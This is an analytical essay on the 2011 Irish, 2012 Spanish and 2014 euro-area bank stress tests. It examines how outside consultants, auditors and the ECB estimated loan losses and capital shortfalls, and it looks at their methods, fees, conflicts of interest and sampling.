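BCG's account, in an appendix, is more critical than the main text. BCG found significant error rates in some portfolios and thought the experts should have reviewed more files. Individual files lacked a lot of information, particularly for commercial property and small businesses, and BCG warned that the samples were "not statistically robust". BlackRock consistently delivered its work late and at first supplied only summaries of its methods, which BCG found not detailed enough to follow.

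BCG still judged BlackRock's approach satisfactory and its results suitably conservative. It blamed most of the weaknesses on the deadline and a shortage of qualified reviewers. BCG itself examined 40 large loans at AIB and Bank of Ireland but did not fully audit the data or the models. It thought material errors were unlikely to remain, though it could not completely rule them out.

The checks mostly gave assurance rather than corrections. The Central Bank did not publish a corrected balance sheet for any bank. When BlackRock lacked good data, it assumed higher losses. BCG noted that the checks on data and loans largely agreed with the loss estimates and seldom raised new problems. The lawyers found missing documents and doubts about the powers of receivers, who take control of property for a lender, but BlackRock expected most of these problems to have no material effect on losses. There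 was no time to assess a minority of them.

Adding a margin for bad data is reasonable when a government needs an answer in three months, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how much of the final loss estimate reflects bad loans and how much reflects bad record-keeping. BCG said that a loan-by-loan method across all portfolios would probably have been more accurate and might have needed fewer conservative assumptions.

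### From €43.1 billion of losses to €24.0 billion of capital

BlackRock projected losses as far ahead as 2040. In the stress scenario they came to €43.1 billion before any allowance for provisions or future income. The Central Bank subtracted €3.0 billion for loans that the banks were going to sell, because it counted the cost of those sales separately. It also subtracted €12.4 billion for loans that would default after 2013. This left €27.7 billion, including €5.9 billion of losses that the banks would realise after 2013 on loans that would default by the end of that year.

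The Central Bank then worked out how much capital the four banks would have at the end of 2013.

| € billion | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Core capital, end of 2010 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Provisions already made | +9.9 | 23.2 |
| Operating profit, 2011–13 | +3.9 | 27.1 |
| Loan losses | −27.7 | −0.6 |
| Losses on loans to be sold | −13.2 | −13.8 |
| Capital increases completed since the end of 2010 | +3.5 | −10.3 |

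The banks' capital would therefore be €10.3 billion below zero. The threshold, a core capital ratio of 6%, required €8.4 billion of capital, so the shortfall was €18.7 billion. The Central Bank added buffers of €5.3 billion, mainly for losses after 2013, which brought the total to €24.0 billion. Of the buffers, €2.3 billion was equity and €3.0 billion was contingent capital, which is debt that converts into shares if the bank gets into difficulty. AIB needed €13.3 billion in all, Bank of Ireland €5.2 billion, Irish Life & Permanent €4.0 billion and EBS €1.5 billion.

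The line for existing provisions helps to explain why the Central Bank did not need to correct the banks' books. If a bank's provisions are €20 million too low, its recorded capital is €20 million too high. The table adds the two together, so the errors cancel. The outside estimate must therefore capture all the losses on the loans, including those that the bank should already have recognised. The method still depends on good data about borrowers and collateral, but not on the bank's judgement of how much it has already lost.

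The €13.2 billion was to cover the expected losses from selling loans below their recorded value. The four banks had €180 of loans for every €100 of deposits and had filled much of the gap with borrowing that was now disappearing. The programme required them to reduce the €180 to €122.50 by the end of 2013, mostly by selling loans or letting borrowers repay them. Barclays Capital, an investment bank, helped the Central Bank challenge the banks' estimates of the losses on these sales.

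### How much came from the outside estimate?

The Central Bank published the banks' forecasts of the provisions they would need alongside its own figures. The table compares stressed losses in billions of euros, with losses on loans to be sold removed from BlackRock's figures.

| | BlackRock, life of the loans | Central Bank, three years | Banks' own forecast, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
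| Commercial property | 10.3 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| Corporate and small business | 9.5 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| Consumer and other | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Total | 40.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |

The Central Bank's total loan-loss estimate is €5.5 billion higher than the banks'. It is about €6.3 billion higher on mortgages and commercial property, where BlackRock relied most heavily on loan-to-value ratios. On business loans, the banks' estimate is €1.2 billion higher, mainly because of AIB. This is partly because BlackRock assumed that banks would take two to four years to deal with troubled small businesses, which pushed some of the losses beyond 2013.

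The comparison is rough because the Central Bank deliberately counted some losses earlier than the accounting rules the banks followed required, and because the two sides started with somewhat different loan balances. If the Central Bank had used the banks' loss estimate of €22.2 billion and changed nothing else, the capital requirement would have been about €18.5 billion instead of €24.0 billion. On this rough measure, the outside estimate accounts for a little under a quarter of the requirement.

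The Central Bank consulted BlackRock's estimates of lifetime loan losses when it set the buffers, and an extreme reading of those estimates would have justified €7.5 billion. If all €5.3 billion of the buffers counts as BlackRock's contribution, its share rises to 45%. That is probably too high, because the Central Bank also cited weak market confidence as a reason for the buffers.

Much of the rest came from policy. Honohan said that selling loans was the largest component, but warned that the figure overstates the cost of the sales, because the banks might also have lost money by keeping the loans. The finance ministry told the Oireachtas that the €13.2 billion does not translate directly into capital, since a bank with fewer loans also needs less capital. Raising the threshold from 4% in March 2010 to 6% added about €2.8 billion. The €24.0 billion also included €6.2 billion that the banks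 still had to raise under the 2010 requirements.

It is easy to overstate how much BlackRock's loss estimates added to the capital that Irish banks had to raise. Nine-tenths of Irish Life & Permanent's loans were mortgages, so BlackRock's mortgage model should have affected it especially strongly. Yet the Central Bank's loss forecast was only €0.9 billion higher than the bank's own, while the bank had to raise €4.0 billion in capital.

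The banks' forecasts may also be the wrong comparison. In March 2010 the Central Bank had overruled the banks with higher loss rates of its own, and it could have done so again without BlackRock. The consultants' effect could therefore be smaller than €5.5 billion, but nobody published a full set of the losses the Central Bank would have chosen without them.

### Was it worth €30 million?

The consultants and their sub-contractors cost about €30 million, including later work on two other banks, as The Irish Times reported in *Stress test fees will cover analysis of Anglo, INBS*. In a reply to the Oireachtas (2012), the Central Bank said its professional fees rose from €7.1 million in 2010 to €36.0 million in 2011, and attributed €29 million of the 2011 total to the capital and liquidity exercises. Honohan called the approach "very expensive", but the fees were about 1% of the €3 billion by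 which the Central Bank had underestimated AIB's needs in 2010, so they were well worth paying if they made another such mistake much less likely.

The Central Bank's way of choosing the consultants is harder to defend. The Irish Times' *Bank test firms hired without tender* reported that it invited several firms to present and estimate their fees, but did not hold a normal tender because of the March deadline. The Irish Examiner's *Central Bank pays out €30m in consultant fees* reported that it later refused to reveal what it had paid each consultant, citing commercial confidentiality. It had published their names and tasks in March 2011, but without the fees, outsiders could not judge how much the work was worth to each firm. The Central Bank did hold a tender for later work in 2012, and BlackRock again won a place, according to the Oireachtas. By then BlackRock had the advantage of having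 built the models.

The accountants drew a separate complaint. In *Big Four, big fees from Central Bank*, The Irish Times asked how every bank the state guaranteed in 2008 had received a clean audit report, and noted that large accounting firms were now earning fees for examining the banks. The Central Bank said in 2011 that it had chosen sub-contractors with no conflict at the bank they were checking. This kept a firm from reviewing its own audits, but would not reassure someone who had lost confidence in the whole profession.

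The Central Bank did not publish a similar criterion for BlackRock, whose parent company invested money around the world, including in Ireland. Ireland's state pension reserve fund, which supplied some of the banks' new capital, employed a BlackRock company to manage shares. The contract dated from 2006 and originally went to a firm that later merged with BlackRock, according to a reply to the Oireachtas. In a 2013 Oireachtas question, opposition politician Pearse Doherty asked the finance minister which Irish assets BlackRock had bought since the 2011 test.

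None of this is evidence that BlackRock distorted its estimates. The pension contract was also for passive investment, in which the manager follows an index rather than choosing individual shares. But a distortion would have been hard to spot, because an investor hoping to buy Irish assets cheaply might prefer high loss estimates, and the Central Bank had also asked for high estimates.

### Too much capital on purpose

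In 2010 the Central Bank had asked for "just enough" capital, but in 2011 it openly asked for more than enough. It called the assumptions about loans "aggressively conservative" and said that BlackRock's lifetime stress losses were unlikely to happen. On publication day Honohan told reporters that because markets were sceptical, the banks had to hold more capital than they actually needed, as Institutional Investor reported. Unlike the Central Bank, Shapiro and Zeng's strategic regulator, which fails a sound bank to look strict, would not disclose what it was doing.

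Irish Life & Permanent's shareholders had reason to object to the amount of new capital, which they argued would shrink their stake unfairly. The bank had a core capital ratio of 10.6% at the end of 2010, and the Central Bank calculated that an immediate injection would raise it to 32.4%. The cost to taxpayers was smaller than the headline figure, because extra capital stays in the bank and still belongs to whoever supplied it. But at the rescue loans' average interest rate of 5.82%, borrowing another €1 billion would cost the state about €58 million a year.

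The best argument for requiring too much capital was what happened in 2010, when the Central Bank required too little. The rescue money also removed the Central Bank's main reason for restraint. A precise loss estimate does little for a bank that the market already distrusts if one more bad surprise would restart withdrawals.

Deliberate pessimism makes the estimate harder to interpret, because nobody can tell exactly how much of it is padding. The Central Bank dealt with this fairly well by publishing milder and harsher loss estimates for each bank and type of loan, over three years and over the life of the loans, next to the banks' own forecasts. A reader who thought BlackRock was too pessimistic about mortgages could substitute a lower number and recalculate the total.

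While BlackRock worked, Central Bank staff tried other assumptions, using new data on how Irish borrowers had moved in and out of arrears in 2009 and 2010. According to Honohan, they found in several cases that somewhat more borrowers would recover than BlackRock projected. The Central Bank still used only BlackRock's estimates.

Leaving out the staff's figures is awkward on technical grounds, because the staff had Irish evidence on exactly the point for which BlackRock had borrowed British evidence. But the Irish data covered only two years, during which banks were putting off repossessions, so some of the apparent recoveries may have been temporary. There was also a practical reason to leave the figures out. The finance minister told the Oireachtas that the Central Bank had hired BlackRock to produce an estimate that international markets would fully believe. If officials had then used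 their own model to lower that estimate, sceptics would have questioned the point of hiring BlackRock.

### A lighter check for Anglo Irish Bank

The four banks did not include Anglo Irish Bank, which had caused the largest losses, or Irish Nationwide. The state already owned both and was winding them down. In May 2011 the Central Bank published the results for these two in an *Addendum to the FMP Final Report*.

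BlackRock assessed Irish Nationwide in much the same way as the first four banks. It projected lifetime losses of €618 million in the milder base scenario and €793 million under stress. The Central Bank had allowed for losses of €719 million in September 2010, and it left the requirement unchanged after BlackRock's assessment.

Anglo was far larger, with €35.8 billion of loans, but BlackRock only reviewed whether earlier estimates were reasonable. The accounting firm PwC had examined Anglo's 100 largest borrowers in 2010, and another consultancy had advised the bank's managers on losses over ten years. BlackRock read both studies and applied the worst loss rates it had found at the first four banks to matching parts of Anglo's portfolio. It then raised the resulting loss estimates because Anglo had lent so much to a few borrowers, had weaker credit controls and had supplied worse data. The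 earlier estimates fell within BlackRock's range, and the Central Bank required no new capital.

The addendum gives BlackRock's reason for each of these adjustments but not its size, so a reader cannot repeat the comparison. The accountants found significantly more errors in Anglo's loan data than in the other banks' data, and many important details existed only on paper. The Central Bank had also used a milder standard for Anglo, basing Anglo's capital on expected lifetime losses of 33.6% of its loans rather than the stress estimate of 46.7%. Honohan put the extra losses in a stress case at about €5 billion.

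There were sensible reasons for the lighter check. Anglo was no longer lending or taking deposits, and its existing deposits had moved to AIB in February, so it did not need to win back depositors. Consultants had also studied its loans only months earlier. But the Irish state would have to pay for any losses it had not already covered, and its estimate of those losses relied on older studies and the least reliable loan data of the six banks.

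## Spain 2012: a second country hires outside estimators

Five of the eight banks that failed the EBA's test in July 2011 were Spanish, but the banks that passed did more harm to Spain's credibility. One of them was Bankia and its parent BFA, a group formed by merging seven savings banks. Bankia sold shares to the public the same month, and the government took control of it in May 2012. The bank had reported a profit of about €300 million for 2011, in accounts its auditor had not signed. On 25 May its new managers restated this as a loss of about €3 billion, and the group asked the state for another €19 billion.

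The EBA had started from balance sheets at the end of 2010, so the restated 2011 accounts do not prove that its figures for Bankia were wrong. But Bankia had misjudged its actual results for a completed year by more than €3 billion, without having to forecast a hypothetical recession, and investors had good reason to question other savings banks' accounts.

In February and May 2012, the government issued two decree-laws ordering banks to add about €52 billion of provisions, mostly against property loans. According to the Ministerio de Economía y Competitividad's *Results of the Independent Evaluation of the Spanish Banking Sector* (2012), such measures did not ease market pressure, because investors still doubted the quality of the banks' assets. On 11 May the cabinet ordered an outside analysis.

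### Two estimates in a month

On 21 May 2012, the Banco de España, Spain's central bank and bank supervisor, hired the American consultancy Oliver Wyman and the German consultancy Roland Berger. In its press note, *Roland Berger y Oliver Wyman evaluarán los balances de la banca española* (2012), the central bank promised to dispel doubts about Spanish bank assets "definitively" and gave the consultants until the second half of June.

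Surprisingly, Spain did not hire BlackRock, which had estimated Ireland's losses. Euromoney's *Spanish banks face up to €62 billion capital shortfall* explained that BlackRock was seen as having a conflict of interest, because it would be looking to buy distressed bank assets in Spain. Oliver Wyman's strong business in Spain gave it local knowledge but also a possible reason not to upset Spanish banks. Euromoney also mentioned political pressure to include a German firm.

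Both consultants worked top-down on 14 banking groups with about 90% of the system's assets. They used the same adverse scenario, in which the economy shrank by 4.1% in 2012, 2.1% in 2013 and 0.3% in 2014, and unemployment reached 27.2%. House prices fell by a quarter from the end of 2011, to 37% below their peak, and land prices fell by three-fifths, to 72% below theirs, according to Euromoney. The banks had to keep a core capital ratio of 6% in this scenario and 9% in a milder baseline.

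The results on 21 June looked close. In the adverse scenario, Roland Berger estimated a capital shortfall of €51.8 billion and Oliver Wyman estimated at most €62 billion. In the baseline scenario, their estimates ranged from €16 billion to €26 billion. The Banco de España published both reports, along with a comparison of them by another consultancy, Promontory.

The loss estimates behind these totals differed widely. Jiménez (2012) reported in El País that Roland Berger projected losses of €119 billion to €170 billion, depending on the scenario, and Oliver Wyman up to €270 billion. Roland Berger expected mortgage arrears to rise sharply, while Oliver Wyman assumed that banks would lose everything on loans secured by certain kinds of land. A year earlier, the Banco de España's director of regulation had told investors in London that he would buy all Spanish land if it was priced at zero.

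The consultants therefore differed by about €100 billion on losses but only about €10 billion on capital. Some of Oliver Wyman's extra losses may have fallen on banks with capital to spare, where they would not add to the shortfall. The firms may also have treated provisions and future income differently. But unless they defined losses differently, at least one of them was badly wrong about how much the banks would lose.

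### What agreement between two estimators is worth

Suppose each estimate equals the true figure plus two errors, one that both estimators share and one of its own. The shared error comes from whatever both took as given, such as the banks' records. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes the shared error completely, so the gap between them provides no information about it. Averaging the estimates doesn't reduce it either. If *c* is the shared error and *e* each estimator's own error, and these errors are unrelated,

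variance of the average's error = var(*c*) + var(*e*)/2.

The table compares two invented pairs of estimators, using standard deviations as the typical size of each error.

| € billion | Mostly shared errors | Mostly separate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 15 | 5 |
| Each estimator's own error | 5 | 15 |
| Typical gap between the estimates | 7 | 21 |
| Error of one estimate | 15.8 | 15.8 |
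| Error of the average | 15.4 | 11.7 |

Hiring a second estimator reduces the error by about a quarter when the two estimators' errors are mostly separate, but by less than 3% when they are mostly shared. The pair with mostly shared errors still looks more convincing because its estimates are closer together.

Oliver Wyman and Roland Berger had the same client, scenario, thresholds and deadline, and both started from balance sheets for the end of 2011 that auditors did not finish checking until August. If banks had recorded bad loans as good ones, both estimates could have been too low. Oliver Wyman allowed for one such error by assuming that banks had classified some developer loans as ordinary business loans. The auditors later found far fewer misclassified loans than it had assumed.

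Two estimators offer better protection than one against a careless or compliant consultant. A government that wanted a low total would have had to influence both firms, and a large error by one would probably have made their estimates visibly different. Ireland lacked this protection, since BCG questioned BlackRock's work but did not produce a rival estimate. Spain had it only for the June total, because in September Oliver Wyman alone estimated how much capital each bank needed.

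### Auditors check one another's clients

Spain's four largest audit firms, Deloitte, PwC, Ernst & Young and KPMG, spent the summer checking the banks' loan files. More than 400 people matched the loan databases to the banks' accounts and reviewed 115,000 loans and other transactions with about 14,000 borrowers. The sample covered 11% of the banking groups' Spanish lending, but 28% of their lending to developers and builders. Six valuation companies also produced 1.7 million house valuations, too many for them to have visited most of the houses.

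The auditors found unmarked refinancing in 21% of the developer sample, compared with 3% for small businesses and 1% for households. Refinancing replaces or extends a loan, sometimes because the borrower cannot repay it. The EBA's published figures could not show the unmarked refinancing.

The missing provisions were smaller than this might suggest. A computerised check of all the loans found a shortfall of €1.0 billion, and the banks had miscalculated the provisions required by decree by €1.3 billion. The sampled developer loans needed another €3.9 billion in provisions, and the other sampled loans €1.5 billion. The ministry called the overall shortfall immaterial, because the €52 billion of provisions required by decree would cover the developer loans. But the auditors had sampled little more than a quarter of developer and construction lending, so the total gap for these loans was probably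 larger than €3.9 billion. Simply multiplying by four would be wrong, because the auditors had not chosen all the loans at random.

Oliver Wyman used a random sample of more than 16,000 transactions to extend the auditors' findings to loans the auditors had not reviewed. Ireland's Central Bank had no such sample in 2010. The auditors finished before the bank-by-bank stress test, so Spain broadly followed the order that Li Ong and Ceyla Pazarbasioglu recommended in their IMF working paper, *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*.

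The same four firms also audited Spain's main banks in ordinary years. To keep the reviews independent, no firm could review a bank it had audited in the previous two financial years. PwC, for example, reviewed Bankia, which it had not audited in that period. Ireland had applied a similar rule. In Spain, though, the firms were reviewing one another's clients, so a firm that embarrassed a competitor might expect the same treatment.

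There is no evidence that any of the firms was lenient. They followed the same instructions, and the Banco de España monitored them weekly with help from BCG, which had also helped manage the Irish programme. A firm with no Spanish bank clients would have been easier to believe, but it might have struggled to find 100 experienced people for the summer.

### Foreign institutions approve the figures

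In May, Spain's secretary of state for the economy chaired the steering committee, and the deputy governor of the Banco de España was vice-chair. For the bank-by-bank test, the European Commission, the ECB, the EBA and the IMF joined the Spanish authorities on two committees. The expert committee met seven times to examine the methods and documents, and the strategic committee took the main decisions and approved the final results. The foreign institutions had also set the scenarios and thresholds, in consultation with Spain.

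This was a larger role than the French and Italian supervisors had in Ireland, where they did not see the final results. A Spanish official who wanted to protect a particular savings bank would have had to persuade four outside bodies to accept the decision, and they would have shared the blame if it went wrong. But these bodies had interests of their own, because euro-area governments were about to lend Spain the money and European officials badly wanted the crisis to end.

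### Fourteen verdicts

Oliver Wyman's bottom-up test appeared on 28 September. In the adverse scenario, the banks lost €270 billion over three years on their Spanish loans and repossessed property. The losses were 43% on developer loans, 17% on loans to small businesses and 4.1% on mortgages. BlackRock had put three-year Irish mortgage losses at 9.2%, in a scenario with a steeper fall in house prices but much lower unemployment.

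The banks had €252 billion to absorb these losses, mainly from provisions, profits and capital above the threshold. The system as a whole was only €18 billion short, because the stronger banks had €39.3 billion to spare. But Santander's spare capital could not cover Bankia's shortfall, and the weaker banks were €57.3 billion short. The table gives the results after tax, which reduced the weaker banks' shortfall to €53.7 billion.

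| Surplus or shortfall, € billion | Baseline (9% threshold) | Adverse (6% threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Santander | +19.2 | +25.3 |
| BBVA | +10.9 | +11.2 |
| CaixaBank and Banca Cívica | +9.4 | +5.7 |
| Kutxabank | +3.1 | +2.2 |
| Sabadell and CAM | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Bankinter | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Unicaja and CEISS | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Ibercaja, Caja3 and Liberbank | +0.5 | −2.1 |
| BMN | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Popular | +0.7 | −3.2 |
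| Banco de Valencia | −1.8 | −3.5 |
| NCG Banco | −4.0 | −7.2 |
| Catalunya Banc | −6.5 | −10.8 |
| BFA-Bankia | −13.2 | −24.7 |

Santander's surplus is larger in the worse recession because the threshold is lower. Bankia alone accounts for 46% of the adverse shortfall, and it and three other state-controlled banks, Banco de Valencia, NCG Banco and Catalunya Banc, account for 86%. These four were already known to be weak, so failing them did little to prove the test's independence. Popular was more awkward to fail because it was a large private lender.

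Planned mergers improved the results. On its own, CEISS was €2.1 billion short and Unicaja had a €0.5 billion surplus, yet as a merged group they passed by €0.1 billion. That is €1.7 billion better than the sum of their separate results, so Unicaja's surplus cannot fully explain the improvement. The ministry also published the figures without any mergers, which raised the total shortfall to €55.9 billion. When AIB passed in 2010, the public did not get a comparable figure that excluded the capital the bank still had to raise.

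### Did the total have to fit under €100 billion?

Euro-area finance ministers agreed on 9 June to lend Spain up to €100 billion for its banks, 12 days before the consultants' first results. Some critics were suspicious that every estimate then came in below that limit. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, argued in *The Real Spanish Bank Bailout Cost* that Oliver Wyman had understated the need by up to €60 billion, and called the relief at staying under €100 billion "suspect at best". It did not allege that anyone had fixed the total.

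Oliver Wyman's treatment of land gave sceptics a more specific reason for doubt. *Oliver Wyman rebaja drásticamente las pérdidas de préstamos para suelo* (Jiménez, 2012) reports that between June and September the firm sharply reduced its estimated losses on loans secured by land. Yet its capital estimate stayed within the June range. Perhaps better data had replaced a crude assumption, and other losses had turned out higher. But Oliver Wyman also had a reputation to protect, and its September figure is not independent confirmation of its own June estimate.

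The threshold also had a large effect on the total. The banks' core capital of €164.8 billion was 9.5% of their risk-weighted assets, so those assets were about €1.7 trillion. Each percentage point on the threshold therefore represented about €17 billion of capital. Requiring 9% in the adverse scenario instead of 6% would have raised the capital the banks needed to hold by roughly €52 billion. The stronger banks could have met much of their share from their surpluses, but the shortfall would still have been much closer to €100 billion with the same loss estimates.

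Even so, the reply to the critics is fairly strong. The 6% threshold matched the one Ireland had used under stress and was higher than the EBA's 5% in 2011. The credit limit was also deliberately generous. ForexLive reported that the IMF had estimated the need at €40 billion, and that the finance ministers had described €100 billion as probably well above what Spain would need. An honest estimate could easily fall below such a limit. The consultants knew the limit before they published, so the dates do not rule out pressure on them. But a total invented to fit under €100 billion would not have needed to be as low as €60 billion.

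Some readers remained unconvinced for other reasons. Oliver Wyman described the adverse scenario as three standard deviations from Spain's long-term average, but a commentator for the financial magazine IFR dismissed that as meaningless. The test was harsher than the EBA's, which he called "rather comical", but this did not reassure him because he did not believe the assumptions about arrears, mortgages and the banks' borrowing costs. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* compares national exercises and similarly finds that the harshest scenarios were not the most believed.

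On the day of the September results, a deputy finance minister said Spain might ask for around €40 billion, according to Open Europe's *Some preliminary thoughts on the stress tests for Spanish banks* (2012). Spain eventually drew €41.3 billion, including €2.5 billion for Sareb, the company set up to take over bad property assets. Banks could cover the rest of their shortfalls by selling assets, raising private capital, transferring property loans to Sareb and imposing losses on holders of their riskier debt.

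The amount of aid drawn is poor evidence that the estimates were right, because officials used the test results to work out how much each bank needed. The loans' later performance is a better check. Euromoney's *NPL disparities spell trouble for Spanish lenders*, published as the ECB prepared its own review, cited research by the investment bank Nomura that found bad loans running about 14% above the 2012 baseline but well below the adverse scenario that had determined the banks' capital needs.

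## The euro area 2014: checking the banks' books before stressing them

Spain had auditors check a sample of loan files before Oliver Wyman produced its final loss estimates. In 2014 the ECB had teams do the same at banks across the euro area, because it was about to become their supervisor and wanted to know what their loans were worth. The exercise, called the comprehensive assessment, combined an asset quality review of the banks' balance sheets at the end of 2013 with a stress test covering 2014 to 2016.

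The ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) puts the total assets of the 130 banks, from 19 countries, at €22.0 trillion. Reviewers examined more than 800 portfolios, which made up 57% of the banks' risk-weighted assets. They studied more than 119,000 borrowers in detail and checked the value of about 170,000 items of collateral. At its height the review employed over 6,000 people, compared with about 400 in Spain two years earlier.

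National supervisors put together a team for each bank from their own staff, outside auditors and property valuers. The bank's own auditor and the officials who supervised it day to day could not take part. All the teams followed the *Asset Quality Review Phase 2 Manual* (2014), which the ECB published seven months before the results.

### Choosing the portfolios

The banks had €16.4 trillion of loans, too many to check file by file. The ECB and the national supervisors therefore chose the portfolios most likely to contain an error that was large relative to the bank's capital. They considered the type of loan, the collateral, the existing provisions and what supervisors already knew about the bank. At almost every bank, the selection had to cover at least half of the risk-weighted assets from lending and half of the portfolios big enough to matter.

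Targeted selection finds more errors than random selection would for the same effort, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the bank. The ECB warned against extending the findings to unselected portfolios because those were probably in better condition. It also made no correction for errors in those portfolios, although they presumably contained some.

Each bank then supplied a "loan tape", a database listing every loan in the chosen portfolios with its category, borrower and missed payments. The teams ran automatic checks for missing or inconsistent entries and compared the bank's computer systems with one another. They needed a reliable tape because they used it to choose which files to read. If a bank had labelled a risky loan as safe, the loan would be in a group from which the teams read few files.

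### A common definition of a bad loan

European banks used different definitions of a bad loan, so two banks with identical loans could report different figures. For example, two banks might each have lent €1,000 million, with borrowers no longer paying on €60 million of it. Each bank expects a loss on €40 million of that, but not on the other €20 million, because those borrowers' houses are worth more than they owe. The bank that counts only the loans on which it expects a loss reports that 4% of its loans are bad, while the bank that counts every loan on which payments have stopped reports 6%.

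An outsider would conclude that the first bank had better borrowers. The difference would also carry over into a stress test, because banks project future defaults largely from their record of past ones. Comparing banks could also mislead supervisors, because without a common definition, the bank with the unusual figure might be the more honest one.

The ECB gave all the banks one definition of a non-performing exposure. A borrower counted as non-performing if any one of its loans met any of three conditions: a material payment was 90 days overdue, the bank had recorded the loan as impaired, or the borrower was in default under EU capital rules, which include borrowers who are unlikely to pay. 57% of the banks already used a definition in line with the ECB's, 28% used a laxer one and 15% a stricter one.

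Applying the definition raised the banks' non-performing exposures from €743.1 billion to €797.7 billion before the file reviewers had reclassified any exposures. The €54.6 billion increase came from the change in definition, which let investors compare bad loans across countries, and not from any deterioration in the loans.

The comparison was still imperfect. Countries kept different thresholds for how large an overdue payment had to be before it counted. The definition also simplified a new EBA standard, mainly in its treatment of forbearance, meaning concessions such as a longer deadline for a borrower in difficulty. Many banks could not yet identify all loans with such concessions in their systems, so the ECB had the people reading the files look for them.

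### Reading the files

For each borrower in the sample, the bank handed over documents that could run to hundreds of pages. The team looked for warning signs such as missed payments, forbearance, or earnings too small to cover the debt payments. It reclassified a borrower with a warning sign as non-performing only if it also concluded that the borrower would not pay everything on time.

The team then worked out how much the bank should have set aside for each non-performing company. If the company could stay in business, the team estimated the cash it would generate for the bank. If not, the team estimated what the collateral would fetch. Suppose a failed company owes €10 million and its building is worth €7 million, or €6.3 million after selling costs. The bank will lose €3.7 million, so if it has set aside only €2 million, it needs another €1.7 million.

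The teams reclassified 6,094 borrowers as non-performing, or 12.2% of those in the sample that the banks had recorded as performing. Country averages ranged from 6% to 32%. The rate for all loans was probably lower, because the teams had deliberately looked at riskier borrowers.

About 44% of the reclassified borrowers had received forbearance, 37% did not earn enough to cover their debt payments, and only 8% had a payment more than 90 days overdue. A borrower could fall into more than one of these groups. The file review had found many of the quiet concessions that the EBA's published figures could not show in 2011.

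The review found little rule-breaking. The teams attributed only 8% of the extra provisions from the file review to breaches of accounting standards. The rest came mostly from the ECB's stricter reading of rules that left room for judgement. A bank could therefore have followed the rules and still have too little capital by the ECB's standard. The ECB did not require banks to put all the corrections into their accounts, but it could make banks hold capital against those corrections.

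### Old valuations

Many provisions depended on what a building or ship was worth, so the teams checked the collateral too. Generally, anything without an outside valuation since the start of 2013 needed a new one. The teams updated about 65,000 recent valuations using price indices and revalued the other 105,000 items in full.

The total value fell about 10%, from €367 billion to €328 billion. Slightly more than half of the drop came from updating old valuations with price indices, which the banks could have done themselves. A bank could delay recognising a loss by not having a property reappraised. Among the revalued properties, those last appraised in 2013 lost 6% of their recorded value, and those last appraised in 2007 lost 39%.

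### From a sample to a portfolio

The teams usually read files covering no more than 20% of a portfolio by value, then used the results to estimate the errors in the rest. To do this, they grouped borrowers by riskiness and loan size.

Suppose a bank has lent €2 billion to 840 companies and recorded all the loans as performing. The reviewers sort the companies into three groups and pick 70 files at random from these groups, taking a larger share of the big, risky borrowers.

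| | Risky, large | Risky, small | Normal risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 40 | 200 | 600 | 840 |
| Loans, € million | 400 | 400 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Files reviewed | 20 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Loans in those files, € million | 200 | 40 | 60 | 300 |
| Misclassified files | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Share misclassified | 25% | 20% | 3.3% | |
| Bad loans found, € million | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| Bad loans projected, € million | 50 | 72 | 38 | 160 |
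| All bad loans, € million | 100 | 80 | 40 | 220 |

The reviewers have found €60 million of misclassified loans and estimate another €160 million in the files they did not open. Ignoring the groups and applying the overall rate of ten in 70 to the unopened files would have given €243 million, which is too high because the reviewers sampled the worst groups most heavily. Grouping the loans also helps avoid the mistake Ireland's Central Bank made with NAMA's first batch.

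The least reliable figure in the table is the one for the normal group, because it rests on a single bad file. That file represents 20 companies, so a reviewer who changed his mind about it would remove €40 million from the total. With one bad file in 30, the usual 95% confidence range for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 17%. The group could contain anywhere from almost no bad loans to about €200 million of them.

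The ECB knew about this problem. If a group's result looked out of line and the sample covered less than 10% of its loans, the teams used the average for all borrowers of similar risk. They could replace a file that gave an abnormal result with another from a reserve list. They could also adjust the estimate for small loans of normal risk, but only with the ECB's agreement. If the total correction was less than 5% of the portfolio's provisions, they counted only the errors they had found and dropped the projection. The manual describes these safeguards mainly as protection against overstating the errors, so they may have led the teams to miss some.

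Larger samples would not have fixed every error. The groups depended on the bank's own risk data, and a reviewer who was too lenient with 70 files would have been too lenient with the other 770 as well. The ECB's sampling rules, reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Stratified Sampling*, also excluded some loans entirely, including consumer loans, loans to the smallest businesses, and loans to companies with very little debt.

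Across the 130 banks, the teams found that another €16.4 billion of provisions was needed for the files they read, and projecting their findings onto unread files added €10.3 billion. For medium-sized companies, the projection added more than the file review did, at €5.6 billion compared with €3.6 billion. Non-performing exposures rose by another €81.3 billion, of which €35.3 billion, or 43%, came from the projection.

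### Testing the banks' models with other models

Banks usually use statistical models to set provisions for thousands of mortgages or credit card loans at once, rather than examining each one. They also make a general provision for loans that look healthy, because some of those borrowers have already lost a job or a big customer but have not yet missed a payment.

The teams built 765 simple "challenger" models and compared their results with the banks' provisions. For household and small-business loans, the manual gives the formula

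provision = *PI* × *EAD* × (1 − *CR*) × *LGL*,

where *PI* is the probability that a loan goes bad within a set period, *EAD* the amount outstanding, *CR* the share of bad loans that recover, and *LGL* the share of the money lost on the rest. With €1,000 million of mortgages, of which 2% go bad within a year, a quarter of those recover and the bank loses 20% on the others, the provision should be €3 million.

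If the bank argues that trouble comes to light within six months, only about 1% of the loans go bad in that time and the provision halves to €1.5 million. The ECB assumed a 12-month period unless the team had detailed data to justify a shorter one. It used the same approach throughout the review, so a bank with poor records generally got the more cautious assumption.

The challenger models produced lower provision estimates than the banks in 49% of portfolios and higher ones in 51%, so by number of portfolios, the banks had set aside too little about as often as too much. This part of the review still added €16.2 billion of provisions because the ECB counted only the shortfalls and did not let banks offset them with excess provisions in other portfolios.

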